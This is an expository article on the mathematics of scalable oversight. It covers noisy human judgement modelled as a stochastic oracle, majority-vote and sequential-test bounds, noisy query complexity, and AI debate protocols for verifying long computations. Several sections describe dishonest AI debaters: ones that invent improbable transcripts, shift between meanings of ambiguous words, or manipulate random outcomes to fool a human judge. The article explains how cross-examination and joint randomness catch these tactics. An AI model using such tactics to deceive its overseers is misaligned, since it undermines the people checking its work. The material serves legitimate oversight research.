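# Verifying computations with noisy human judgement: stochastic oracles and constant advantage

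## What does it mean to treat human judgement as a random oracle?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can check the work of AI systems when it is too long or too difficult to check directly. Researchers who study this mathematically replace the human judge with an oracle, a black box that returns "yes" or "no" to any question, and try to prove how much a person can verify with only a few questions. A stochastic oracle draws every answer at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. The central result about stochastic oracles comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), who proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that two competing AI systems can help a person verify a long computation with a number of human answers that does not grow with the computation's length. Their proof requires the computation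 to reach the right verdict with a constant advantage over guessing, and not to react too strongly to small shifts in the answers.

### A contract too long to read

The motivating example in that paper is a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage has to be checked because a single character can matter, and the paper cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. No formula exists for whether a passage is right, since its words refer to things in the world and people (in the worst case, a judge in court) have to interpret them. But having an expert read a whole contract carefully is far too expensive when it produces only one training label for the model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes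 or no for each law that the company may have broken.

The developers would like to get a verdict on a whole contract by showing human raters a handful of its sentences, the same number whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. Picking the sentences at random won't work, because if one sentence in a thousand is bad, a random sample of five will include it only one time in 200.

### The oracle and the machine that consults it

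In computer science, an oracle is a function that a program can call without access to its inner workings. The program sends a question as a string of bits and receives one bit in return (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and the exchange counts as a single step. In this literature the oracle mainly stands for human judgement, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let it stand for search results, camera observations or the output of other software.

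Human judgement is treated as a black box because nobody can write the code for a question such as "would a careful reader accept this clause?". Complexity theory has long had methods, known as interactive proofs, that let a weak verifier check the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover. These methods need an exact definition of the task, such as the code of a program that recognises a correct solution. The main theorems about interactive proofs also become false once computations may call an arbitrary black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for the view that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it holds for every possible oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) states that all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human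 judgement as a black-box oracle.

The oracle answers small questions. The long piece of work is a computation M, formally a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step program) that can also query the oracle. In practice M is a set of instructions in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Much of this is routine, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so M consults the oracle at that point. For the contract, M might go through the clauses in order, ask the oracle whether each one states what the parties agreed, and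 combine the answers into one output.

M runs for T steps and writes one bit at each step. The resulting string of T bits is the transcript, and its last bit is M's output. For a language model that follows instructions, the transcript is the text the model produces along the way. With a thousand clauses, the transcript contains at least a thousand oracle answers, and running M on real people would require them to give every one. M describes the check that people would carry out if they had unlimited patience, and the practical problem is to learn what M would output without carrying out that check.

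It remains to say when M's output is any good. Take a yes-or-no question that one can ask about many inputs, such as "is this contract in order?", and let L be the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. M decides the question if, for every input x,

- when x is in L, M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3;
- when x is not in L, M outputs 1 with probability below 1/3.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, specify that these probabilities are over both M's own coin tosses and the oracle's answers. The definition does not allow intermediate probabilities on any input, so if M outputs 1 with probability 1/2 on even one contract, it does not decide the question.

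### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game for answering questions that a person could not answer alone. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that the players chose to dispute, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

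In the mathematical version, the two systems are provers, A and B. A claims that M outputs 1 (the contract is in order), and B disputes this. They exchange messages, and a verifier V reads some of them, asks the oracle a few questions, and outputs 1 to accept A's claim or 0 to reject it. If B objects to clause 412, V needs human answers only about that clause.

All three parties can consult the oracle, but only V's questions go to a human rater. When A or B asks a question, the AI system predicts what a person would say, based on what it learned about people in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only V's questions, since only those take up a person's time.

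Two numbers describe how far one can rely on V's verdict:

- Completeness is the lowest probability with which V accepts a true claim, given that A argues honestly and B does whatever it likes.
- Soundness is the highest probability with which V accepts a false claim, given that B argues honestly and A does whatever it likes.

"Soundness" is a slightly awkward term, since a good protocol has a *low* soundness number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require completeness above one half and soundness below it. For an oracle with fixed answers they reach the ideal values of 1 and 0, and for a stochastic oracle their theorem gives 3/5 and 2/5. These guarantees hold only if the prover on the side of the truth plays honestly and competently.

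### Answers as random draws

The 2018 proposal modelled the judge as a fixed procedure that takes a statement and returns one bit. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this was a simplification and wrote that the real judges would be "fuzzy humans". They also saw that randomness would cause problems for their method of checking a long simulation. In that method, one player gives the simulation's state at the halfway point, the other chooses which half contains the lie, and they repeat this until a single step remains. If every step involves some randomness, a dishonest player can pick the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Five years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to solve it, among others, and the slides for their conference talk list "Human Judgement is Noisy" first among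 the challenges for the older model.

A stochastic oracle attaches to each question z a probability p(z) that the answer is "yes". Each time z is asked, the oracle draws a new answer with that probability, independently of every other draw. Holland and colleagues state explicitly that this includes repetitions of the same question. If p(z) is 3/4, four requests may return yes, yes, no, yes, and the "no" does not change the probability that a fifth request returns "yes". An oracle with fixed answers is the special case in which every p(z) is 0 or 1. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes the human oracle slightly more generally, as a map from each question to a probability distribution over answers.

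Some later work drops the randomness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and the paper by Li and colleagues go back to an oracle with one fixed answer per question.

Whoever applies the model decides what the randomness represents. It may be disagreement between raters, one rater's changes of mind from day to day, or an ambiguous question that people read in different ways. The formulas are the same in each case, but independence between draws is more plausible in some cases than in others. If 75% of the answers to a question are "yes", it could be that three quarters of the raters always say yes and the rest always say no, or that every rater says yes three times out of four. If each request goes to a new rater, picked at random from a large pool, both situations fit the model and no amount of data can distinguish them. If two requests go to the same rater, the answers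 always match in the first situation but match only five times in eight in the second (9/16 for two yeses plus 1/16 for two noes). A rater who remembers an earlier answer also doesn't provide an independent draw when asked again. Independence therefore depends on how the answers are collected as much as on the people who give them.

An unclear question can be rephrased, and Chen and colleagues mention rephrasing, along with asking several people, as a way to make a computation less dependent on any one answer. In the formal model, however, a rephrased question is a different question with its own probability, which the model doesn't relate to the original one. A better wording might move the probability from 75% to 98%, or to 40%.

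### Two kinds of advantage

A coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. "Advantage" is how far a probability of being right exceeds one half, and in this subject the word can refer to two different things.

The answer advantage is the amount by which the probability that a single response is right exceeds 1/2. If a rater is right 60% of the time about whether clause 12 permits subletting, the answer advantage is 0.1. The verdict advantage is the same quantity for the verdict of a whole computation or protocol. If M decides a question in the sense defined above, its verdict is right with probability above 2/3 on every input, so its verdict advantage is more than 1/6. A verdict advantage is constant if it stays above some fixed positive number however large the problem becomes. A computation that is right with probability 1/2 + 1/T has an advantage, but not a constant one, because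 1/T shrinks towards zero as the computation grows.

The 2023 theorem assumes that M has a constant verdict advantage. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe its scope as any computation that "outputs the correct answer with a constant advantage over random guessing". This differs from assuming that raters do slightly better than chance, and neither assumption implies the other.

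Take first a contract with 100 clauses, all of them in order. M asks one rater about each clause and outputs 1 only if all hundred raters approve. Each rater is right 90% of the time, an answer advantage of 0.4, which is large. M then outputs 1 with probability 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000, so it rejects practically every good contract. Seven clauses are already enough to push the probability below one half. The raters are fine and the computation is useless. (One could mend it by asking several raters about each clause and taking the majority, but that would be a different M.)

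For the reverse case, let M test whether a clause is *ambiguous*. M asks three raters whether the clause permits subletting, and outputs 1 if they do not all agree. Suppose people split evenly over ambiguous clauses, so that each answer is a coin toss. The three raters then disagree with probability 3/4. Suppose also that 95% of people give the same answer on clear clauses, so that the three raters disagree with probability about 14%. The first probability is above 2/3 and the second is below 1/3, so M decides whether a clause is ambiguous. Its verdict advantage is at least 1/4, even though the individual answers about ambiguous clauses have no answer advantage.

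To show that the theorem applies to a task, we therefore need to know how M uses the raters' answers, not just have evidence that the raters beat chance.

### What counts as correct

The example of the contract with 100 clauses assumed that there is a fact about each clause, which a rater judges correctly 90% of the time. The formal model contains no such facts, and its definition of deciding connects M to the world only through the probabilities p(z). If public opinion about a clause changed and p(z) fell from 0.9 to 0.2, M might output 0 on a contract where it used to output 1. L would then be a different set, and the correct verdict on that contract would have changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for contracts, where they take human judgement to define correctness.

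No single answer is therefore an error. In the caffeine example, suppose A leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. A has to state how likely a person is to say that the study contains a clear flaw, for instance 3/4, but does not have to establish that the flaw is real. If B objects, the question goes to human raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The raters who see no flaw have not made a mistake, since A's estimate already allowed for one in four raters seeing none. A would be wrong if the raters split evenly.

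An answer advantage must therefore be measured against some standard of correctness. The standard can come from outside the model, such as a later court ruling on the clause. Alternatively, the right answer can be defined as the one most people would give. The answer advantage is then the distance between p(z) and one half, which is never negative, so people never do worse than a coin toss on any question. That should make a reader suspicious, because a mistake that most people make would count as the correct answer.

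## How does repetition turn a small advantage into a reliable answer?

Suppose one rater judges a clause correctly with probability a = 1/2 + g, where g is the answer advantage. To be more certain, a verifier can ask n raters the same question and take the majority answer, with n odd to avoid ties. If the answers are independent, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as n grows, and the proof is short.

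### The majority of n answers

Let the lead L be the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so that the majority is wrong exactly when L is negative. Pick any number s greater than 1. The quantity s^(−L) is always positive, and it exceeds 1 whenever L is negative, so the probability of a negative lead can't be larger than the average value of s^(−L). Each right answer multiplies this quantity by 1/s and each wrong answer multiplies it by s. Because the answers are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

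P(majority wrong) ≤ (a/s + (1 − a)s)^n

The right-hand side is smallest when s is the square root of a/(1 − a). It then equals (4a(1 − a))^(n/2), which is the same as (1 − 4g²)^(n/2). This is Chernoff's bound for a majority vote. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), a simpler form follows, known as Hoeffding's bound:

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2g²n)

The argument works only if g is positive, since otherwise no s above 1 makes the bound useful. If most people get a question wrong, the same algebra shows that repetition makes the wrong answer nearly certain. The argument also requires independence, because without it the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages.

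The verifier needs at most ln(1/δ)/(2g²) answers, rounded up, to push the error below δ. For an error of 1%, that is about 2.3/g². Adding up the binomial probabilities of a wrong majority gives the exact numbers, which are lower.

| Accuracy of one answer | Advantage g | Answers by Hoeffding's bound | Answers by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 83 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 231 | 133 |
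| 51% | 0.01 | 23,026 | 13,527 |

Hoeffding's bound gives about 1.7 times as many answers as are necessary. Chernoff's form is hardly better, at 79 answers instead of 83 in the top row. But both depend on g and δ in the right way. In Hoeffding's bound, reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of answers, while reducing the advantage to a tenth of its size multiplies the number by a hundred.

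### Why about 1/g² answers are necessary

Among n answers, the number of right ones exceeds n/2 by gn on average, but that number also varies at random, typically by about half the square root of n. The advantage can be told apart from chance only once gn is clearly larger than this variation, which takes a number of answers proportional to 1/g².

This explains why a majority vote needs so many answers, but a cleverer rule might conceivably do better. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, proved a lower bound that excludes this. Their theorem concerns a search for a single "yes" among K noisy bits, and with K = 1 it covers one question. Whatever rule the verifier uses, there is a case in which it errs with probability at least

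1/4 × exp(−nD), where D = 2g × ln((1/2 + g)/(1/2 − g)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one answer gives, on average, about whether "yes" or "no" is right. For small g it is close to 8g², so the number of answers needed grows at least in proportion to 1/g² as g shrinks, however the answers are combined. Reducing the error to 1% requires at least 14 answers at an accuracy of 2/3, at least 40 at 60%, and at least about 4,000 at 51%.

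The same arithmetic holds for a verdict advantage if one can run the whole computation or protocol many times with fresh answers and take the majority verdict. A machine M that decides a question gives the right verdict with probability above 2/3, so 47 runs reduce the error to 1%, however long each run is. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, which correspond to a verdict advantage of 0.1, so 133 independent debates would reduce the error to 1%.

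Suppose a machine that runs for T steps has a verdict advantage of 1/T. With a thousand steps its advantage is 0.001, and by Hoeffding's bound 2.3 million runs are enough. With ten thousand steps, 230 million are enough. The lower bound shows that at least about 400,000 runs are needed in the first case and 40 million in the second. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of steps, and each run also takes longer. If the advantage is constant, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of steps, which is why theorems about amplification assume a constant advantage.

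### Stopping early

Asking 133 people is wasteful if the first 30 all agree. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method, originally for industrial quality control, in which you check the answers as they come in and stop as soon as one side is far enough ahead.

For yes-or-no answers of known accuracy, "far enough" means a fixed lead k. One "yes" and one "no" cancel exactly, so a lead of 12 carries the same weight after 12 answers as after 100. Each answer in the lead multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a), and the verdict is therefore wrong with probability

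1/(1 + (a/(1 − a))^k).

At 60% accuracy, each extra answer in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5. A lead of 12 gives odds of about 130 to 1, or an error below 1%.

With each answer, the right side gains an average of 2g on the wrong side, so a lead of k takes at most k/(2g) answers on average. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives a full proof. By its formula, reaching a 1% error rate takes an average of at most 21 answers at 2/3 accuracy, 60 at 60%, and 5,750 at 51%, each less than half of what a fixed majority vote needs. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer answers on average. The number of answers still grows as 1/g², because a smaller g raises both the lead required and the number of answers needed to gain each point of it.

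The verifier chooses the lead for an assumed accuracy, so its verdict is less reliable if raters are less accurate than assumed. Suppose it waits for a lead of 12, chosen for raters who are right 60% of the time, but on this question they are right only 51% of the time. It will still stop, after about 140 answers on average, but its verdict will be wrong 38% of the time.

### A computation with T questions

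So far we have considered a single question to the oracle. A machine M that consults the oracle at many steps may go wrong at any of them, and we assume here that the verifier has no help finding the steps where errors are likely.

By the standard union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are related. If M asks T questions and the verifier tolerates a total error probability of δ, it is enough for each majority to be wrong with probability at most δ/T. By Hoeffding's bound, ln(T/δ)/(2g²) answers per question are then enough. This number grows slowly with T. At 60% accuracy, every tenfold increase in T adds about 115 answers per question. The total number of answers grows like T log T.

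In the previous section's example, a contract has 100 clauses and raters are right 90% of the time. With one rater per clause, M approved a good contract about 3 times in 100,000. With 13 raters per clause, the majority is wrong about a given clause about once in 10,000 cases, so the verdict on the whole contract is wrong at most 1% of the time. That takes 1,300 answers. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, 13 raters per clause would make about one mistake on average. Keeping the error rate at or below 1% takes 23 raters per clause, or 230,000 answers.

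### Which tasks escape the logarithm

The union bound shows that log T repetitions per question are enough, but not that they are necessary. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) shows that whether they are necessary depends on the task. The paper studies noisy decision trees, which are procedures that choose each question based on the answers so far, where each answer is independently wrong with some constant probability. Repeating each question about log d times makes any procedure with d questions reliable despite the noise. For some tasks this is the best possible, while others need only a constant factor more questions than they would without noise.

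The contract check is one of the tasks that escape. It asks whether *all* clauses are in order, which is the logical AND of the individual answers. The trick is to treat the two kinds of mistake differently. If the verifier wrongly condemns a clause, it rejects a good contract, and since it has a hundred chances to make this mistake, it should require strong evidence. Wrongly passing a clause matters only if the clause is faulty, and one faulty clause is all the verifier has to catch, so weaker evidence is enough. With raters who are right 90% of the time, the verifier could go through the clauses in order as follows:

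- pass a clause once the answers "fine" lead by 3;
- reject the whole contract once the answers "faulty" lead by 5.

The verifier accepts a faulty clause with probability at most 1/9³, or 1 in 729. It rejects a good clause with probability at most 1/9⁵, or 1 in 59,049, so the chance of rejecting any of a hundred good clauses is less than 0.2%. A good clause takes 3.75 answers on average, because the lead grows by an average of 0.8 per answer and the verifier usually stops when it reaches 3. The whole contract therefore takes about 375 answers instead of 1,300. The lead required for rejection grows with the logarithm of the number of clauses, from 5 for a hundred clauses to 7 for 10,000, but good clauses rarely come near it, so the average stays at 3.75 answers per clause.

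This works only if the verifier can use earlier answers to decide how often to ask about each clause. *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* reports that if the verifier must fix those numbers in advance, it again needs on the order of N log N answers for N clauses. Sending raters all the questions at once therefore takes more answers than sending them in rounds.

Finding the largest of N items by comparing them in pairs also avoids this overhead. Feige and colleagues use a tournament that they liken to the NBA championship. Each match is one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Most teams are eliminated early, when matches are short, so the total is only about 3N games. The tournament finds the best team as long as that team wins all its own matches, so mistakes in matches between weaker teams do no harm. As matches get longer, the best team's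 chance of losing one shrinks so fast that the sum over all rounds stays bounded.

Binary search places an item in a sorted list of N entries by comparing it with the middle entry, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes about log N comparisons. Repeating each one to guard against error would add a further factor of log log N. This repetition is unnecessary because later comparisons tend to contradict a wrong turn soon after it happens, and the procedure can then step back. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) extends the idea to searches with other kinds of yes-or-no questions, where repetition also adds a logarithmic factor that a subtler method avoids.

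Sorting N items without noise takes about N log N comparisons. Repeating each comparison to correct for noise raises this to about N (log N)², but Feige and colleagues found a method that needs only a constant multiple of N log N. Gu and Xu later determined the constant. When comparisons are right 90% of the time, sorting a long list takes about 2.28 times N log₂ N comparisons. Earlier bounds had only put this factor between 1.88 and 6.21.

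Other tasks pay in full. If the question is whether the number of faulty clauses is even, a single undetected mistake reverses the verdict, and no clause is ever safe to dismiss on weak evidence. Here are the main cases, for a fixed accuracy and a fixed permitted error, with constant factors left out:

| Task | Questions without noise | Questions with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Are all N clauses in order? | N | N |
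| Are at least half of N clauses in order? | N | N log N |
| Is the number of faulty clauses even? | N | N log N |
| Find the largest of N items | N | N |
| Find a place in a sorted list of N items | log N | log N |
| Sort N items | N log N | N log N |
| Merge two sorted lists of N items | N | N log N |
| Is a network with N nodes connected? | N² | N² log N |

The questions about all clauses and about half the clauses are both threshold questions, of the form "are there at least K faulty clauses?" Feige and colleagues found that answering such a question takes on the order of N log m judgements, where N is the number of clauses and m is the smaller of K and N − K. Checking whether at least three clauses are faulty therefore takes fewer judgements than settling a close count near the middle, where any misjudged clause could change the answer.

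*Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) proves the result about networks. Each question asks whether two given nodes are linked, and the crude method of asking about every pair log N times is optimal up to a constant factor. By contrast, finding a triangle (three nodes that are all linked to each other) does not require the extra factor of log N.

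The same paper looks for a general reason why some tasks need the extra logarithmic factor. It uses a task's total influence, which is the average number of single answers in a random input that would reverse the verdict if flipped. For the even-or-odd question, the total influence is N, because flipping any answer always reverses the verdict. For "are all clauses in order?" it is almost zero, because a random input has many faulty clauses and fixing one doesn't change the verdict. Any task with a total influence proportional to N needs on the order of N log N noisy answers. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) extends this to every yes-or-no function, showing that a total influence of I requires at least on the order of I log I noisy answers.

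A task can have low influence and still need the full logarithmic factor of extra repetition. Deciding whether at least half the clauses are in order is one example, with an influence of only about the square root of N. The 2026 paper covers this case with a finer measure, based on inputs near the borderline rather than random ones. The bound from that measure isn't tight for every function either, so no complete rule yet predicts which tasks need the extra factor.

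All of these results assume that the raters' accuracy stays above some fixed level, which is often too optimistic for comparisons. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Outcomes are clear far from the true dose, but close to it each test is almost a coin toss, and the number of tests needed, which grows as 1/g², becomes very large. The usual remedy is to accept any answer within a set margin of the true one. A verifier who asks people to rank contracts by quality would have the same problem with contracts of nearly equal quality.

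### A million steps by vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies step-by-step repetition using a language model in place of human raters. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

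Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves. For each move, they gave a small model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. They sampled fresh responses until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed that answer on to the next step. This is Wald's rule with a lead of 3. If every step has accuracy a, and each right answer competes with a single wrong one, all s steps come out right with probability

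(1 + ((1 − a)/a)^k)^(−s).

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand per step. At exactly that rate, a single response per step would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. A lead of 2 would leave about one error, and a lead of 3 would reduce the chance of any error to about one in a thousand. The lead must grow with the logarithm of s, so the total number of responses grows like s log s, as the union bound suggests. The run finished with no errors after more than three million responses. Almost all of these were among the first three votes at each step.

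Voting on single steps mattered. A run without votes would succeed with a probability of about 10^(−456), so a majority vote over complete runs would have no advantage to amplify. Voting on several moves at once also works badly. By the paper's calculation, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

The assumption that errors are independent held less well. The team discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in these. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong at far more steps than the one or two expected from independent errors. Even with the filter, one step took 18 votes because its error rate was much higher than that of most other steps. Two of the wrong responses there treated the bottom disk on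 a peg as the top one. The right answer still won under the ordinary voting rule, and its lead grew when the team drew more responses afterwards. If a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one at that step, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

The puzzle was also unusual in that every step has a known right answer, so the team could measure the model's accuracy on a sample of steps in advance and choose the lead to match. Someone checking a contract has no known answers to measure accuracy against, and a lead chosen for the wrong accuracy can fail badly, as in the example with 51% accuracy.

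### The cost that remains

Collecting three answers for each of a million steps is affordable with a small language model but not with people, and a better voting rule would do little to change that. The lower bound by Zhu and colleagues also applies to the contract check, where it grows in proportion to the number of clauses. For a thousand clauses and an error of 1%, a verifier with a fixed budget needs at least 1,832 answers from raters who are right 90% of the time, and nearly 40,000 from raters who are right 60% of the time.

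Perfect raters would reduce the number of questions only to about a thousand, because a verifier working alone still has to ask about practically every clause. Any clause it skips could be the faulty one.

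## How can two debaters reduce the human questions to a fixed number?

If a computation's output depends on every answer being right, a verifier helped by one untrusted AI system still has to check the answer for every clause, as Chen and colleagues explain. But a second system that gains by exposing the first can point the verifier to the clause that matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built two protocols on this idea, one for people whose answers never vary and one for people who answer randomly.

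### When the answers never vary

Suppose first that the oracle gives the same answer every time it receives the same question. A claims that M outputs 1, and B disputes this. The protocol has three steps:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of M, all T bits of it.
2. B names one step where A wrote the wrong bit, and lists the earlier bits that M reads at that step.
3. V reads those earlier bits, carries out that one step itself, and accepts A's claim if the result matches what A wrote. If the step is a question to the oracle, V asks a person.

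If A's claim is true, A can write the true transcript, and any step that B names will pass. If the claim is false, the true transcript ends in 0. A's version has to end in 1 to support the claim, so at least one of its bits does not follow from the earlier ones. B finds that bit by running M and comparing the two transcripts.

V checks each step using the earlier bits as A wrote them. Suppose A writes at step 40 that a person would approve a clause that people reject, and reasons correctly from there on. Many later bits will differ from the true transcript, but only step 40 fails the check.

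Theorem 5.3 of the paper states that for any computation of T steps whose questions are at most l bits long, the honest debater needs O(T log T) time. V needs O(l log T) time and a constant number of human answers (in this protocol, at most one). The honest side always wins. The logarithm appears because writing down a position in the transcript takes about log T bits.

B can find the wrong step only because both sides have agreed on M in advance and B can run it. Without such an agreed procedure, a debater can fail to find the flaw in an argument. In *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a debate in which one person played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that an argument based on the Bernoulli principle was wrong, because it seemed to imply that a perpetual motion machine was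 possible, but she couldn't say which part was at fault. The need for an explicit M is one reason Li and colleagues say the 2023 protocols solve a more limited class of problems than debate was meant to.

### Cross-examination

Theorem 5.3 applies to debate with cross-examination. In this setting, the debaters and V can question independent copies of either debater, which cannot communicate with each other, and V can pick out a few bits of the transcript without reading the rest. This is easy to arrange with language models, by running the same model several times or by deleting the earlier messages of the debate from its context before questioning it.

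Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters in their experiments kept escaping through ambiguous wording. In one of their examples, a debater wrongly claims that there are five primes up to 10, on the grounds that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct (5 and 7), but the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the second count is wrong. In an ordinary debate, the debater can switch to whichever meaning suits the objection. Under cross-examination, the opponent asks an earlier copy of the debater what "between" means before choosing an objection. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so the debater must either settle on one meaning or risk giving inconsistent answers that the opponent can show to the judge.

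Without cross-examination, V has to read every message in full, so A can't hand over the whole transcript. Theorem 5.1 covers this case with the halving method from the 2018 proposal, in which B repeatedly picks the half of the run that contains the error. V's time grows with the size of M's memory, because V has to read about log T complete descriptions of that memory.

Barnes and colleagues also worried about training debaters with cross-examination, which rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others. They suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

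### Why random answers break the simple protocol

With a stochastic oracle, there is no single true transcript. If three quarters of people approve a clause, M will record "yes" there in about three quarters of its runs and "no" in the rest, and neither answer is a mistake. If V asked one person about the clause and compared the reply with A's transcript, an honest A that had written "yes" would lose a quarter of the time.

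A dishonest A could also choose whichever answers it liked. Suppose 40% of people think a rule is fair, and M asks 1,000 people whether it is fair and outputs 1 if more than half say yes. A writes a transcript with 600 yeses. An honest run would practically never produce so many, but a person could easily have given each one, so B cannot point to any single step as wrong.

One remedy is to make A commit to probabilities, which V can compare with the frequency of real answers. But small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose M asks T questions and outputs 1 only if every answer is "yes". M outputs 1 with certainty if everyone always says yes, but only about 37% of the time if each answer is "yes" with probability 1 − 1/T. If T is 1,000, V would have to ask one of the questions about a thousand times before it could expect a single "no". Checking one step would then take about as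 many answers as running M on real people.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that M is K-Lipschitz, meaning its chance of outputting 1 changes by less than K times the largest change in the oracle's probabilities. Every machine that runs for T steps satisfies this for some K proportional to T, so the assumption only helps when K is much smaller than T. Small errors hardly affect an average of many answers, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, but they make it impossible to tell whether the number of yes answers is odd.

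### The protocol for random answers

A and B now carry out a run of M together, one step at a time. At each step:

1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that M reads at this step.
2. A and B jointly produce a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The next bit is 1 if the random number is no larger than A's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. B may stop the debate, and should do so if A's probability is wrong.

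If B never stops the debate, V outputs the last bit of the run. If B stops it, V asks people the question from that step many times and calculates the share of "yes" answers. If this share differs from A's probability by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up, V outputs 0 and B wins. Otherwise V outputs 1 and A wins. For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, a sixth of a percentage point. The number of answers V collects is proportional to d² and does not depend on T.

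Most steps of M don't involve the oracle. At those steps the earlier bits determine the next one, so the correct probability is 0 or 1, and V can check it by running the step, without asking anyone.

The joint random number prevents A from inventing 600 yeses. If A could draw the number alone, it could state the correct probability of 40% at every step and then claim that it got 600 yeses by chance. Instead, A asks a separate copy of B for a number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. If the numbers are 0.83 and 0.46, the sum is 1.29 and the result is 0.29. If at least one side picks its number uniformly at random and the other side can't see it first, every result is equally likely, whatever number the other side picks.

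The questions go to copies that can't communicate because if A could see B's number, it could choose its own to produce any result it wanted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use an outside source of randomness in a version of the protocol that they checked with proof-verification software. This also removes the need for copies that coordinate with or surprise each other, a requirement that had worried Barnes and colleagues.

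A has to state its probability before it knows the random number. Otherwise it could choose the bit it wanted and then adjust the probability to fit.

B may see the bit before deciding whether to object and stop the debate. This gives B no real advantage, because V tests A's stated probability and ignores the bit. If that probability is accurate, B will almost certainly lose by objecting, however unlucky the bit was for B. B can object only once, so a mistaken objection at step 3 loses the debate even if A would have made a serious error at step 900.

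Holland and colleagues restate the protocol, and their description says that A wins if nobody stops the debate. Their list of steps instead follows the original, in which V outputs the last bit. The difference matters because the first rule would let A win with any false claim by stating every probability correctly, which leaves B no grounds to object. Under the original rule, such a debate is an honest run of M, which ends in 1 less than a third of the time when the claim is false.

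### The caffeine study

Suppose the disputed claim in the meta-analysis on caffeine and learning is that caffeine helps. A carries out the researcher's instructions and lists whatever someone would need to check the work, such as the passages from each study that explain why it was included or excluded.

Suppose the search finds 60 studies, and in the seventeenth the students knew whether they had received caffeine. A states that a person would see a clear flaw in this study with probability 3/4. If the joint random number is 0.29, the bit is 1 and the study is excluded. If the number is 0.91, the study stays in, although most people would see a flaw in it. B can't object to either outcome, only to the figure of 3/4.

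If B objects, V sends the passages about this study to raters. Suppose V asks 1,000 people and allows a difference of up to 5 percentage points from A's claimed 75% (the sample size and tolerance are invented to keep the example small). If 741 raters see a clear flaw (74.1%), A wins. If 512 do, B wins. When the true share is 75%, the sample will be off by more than 5 points less than once in a thousand times, so an honest A will almost always win. When the true share is 70%, the edge of the tolerance, A and B are about equally likely to win.

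The paper's tolerance for K = 1 is thirty times narrower, so V would need about 900 times as many raters to meet it with the same reliability.

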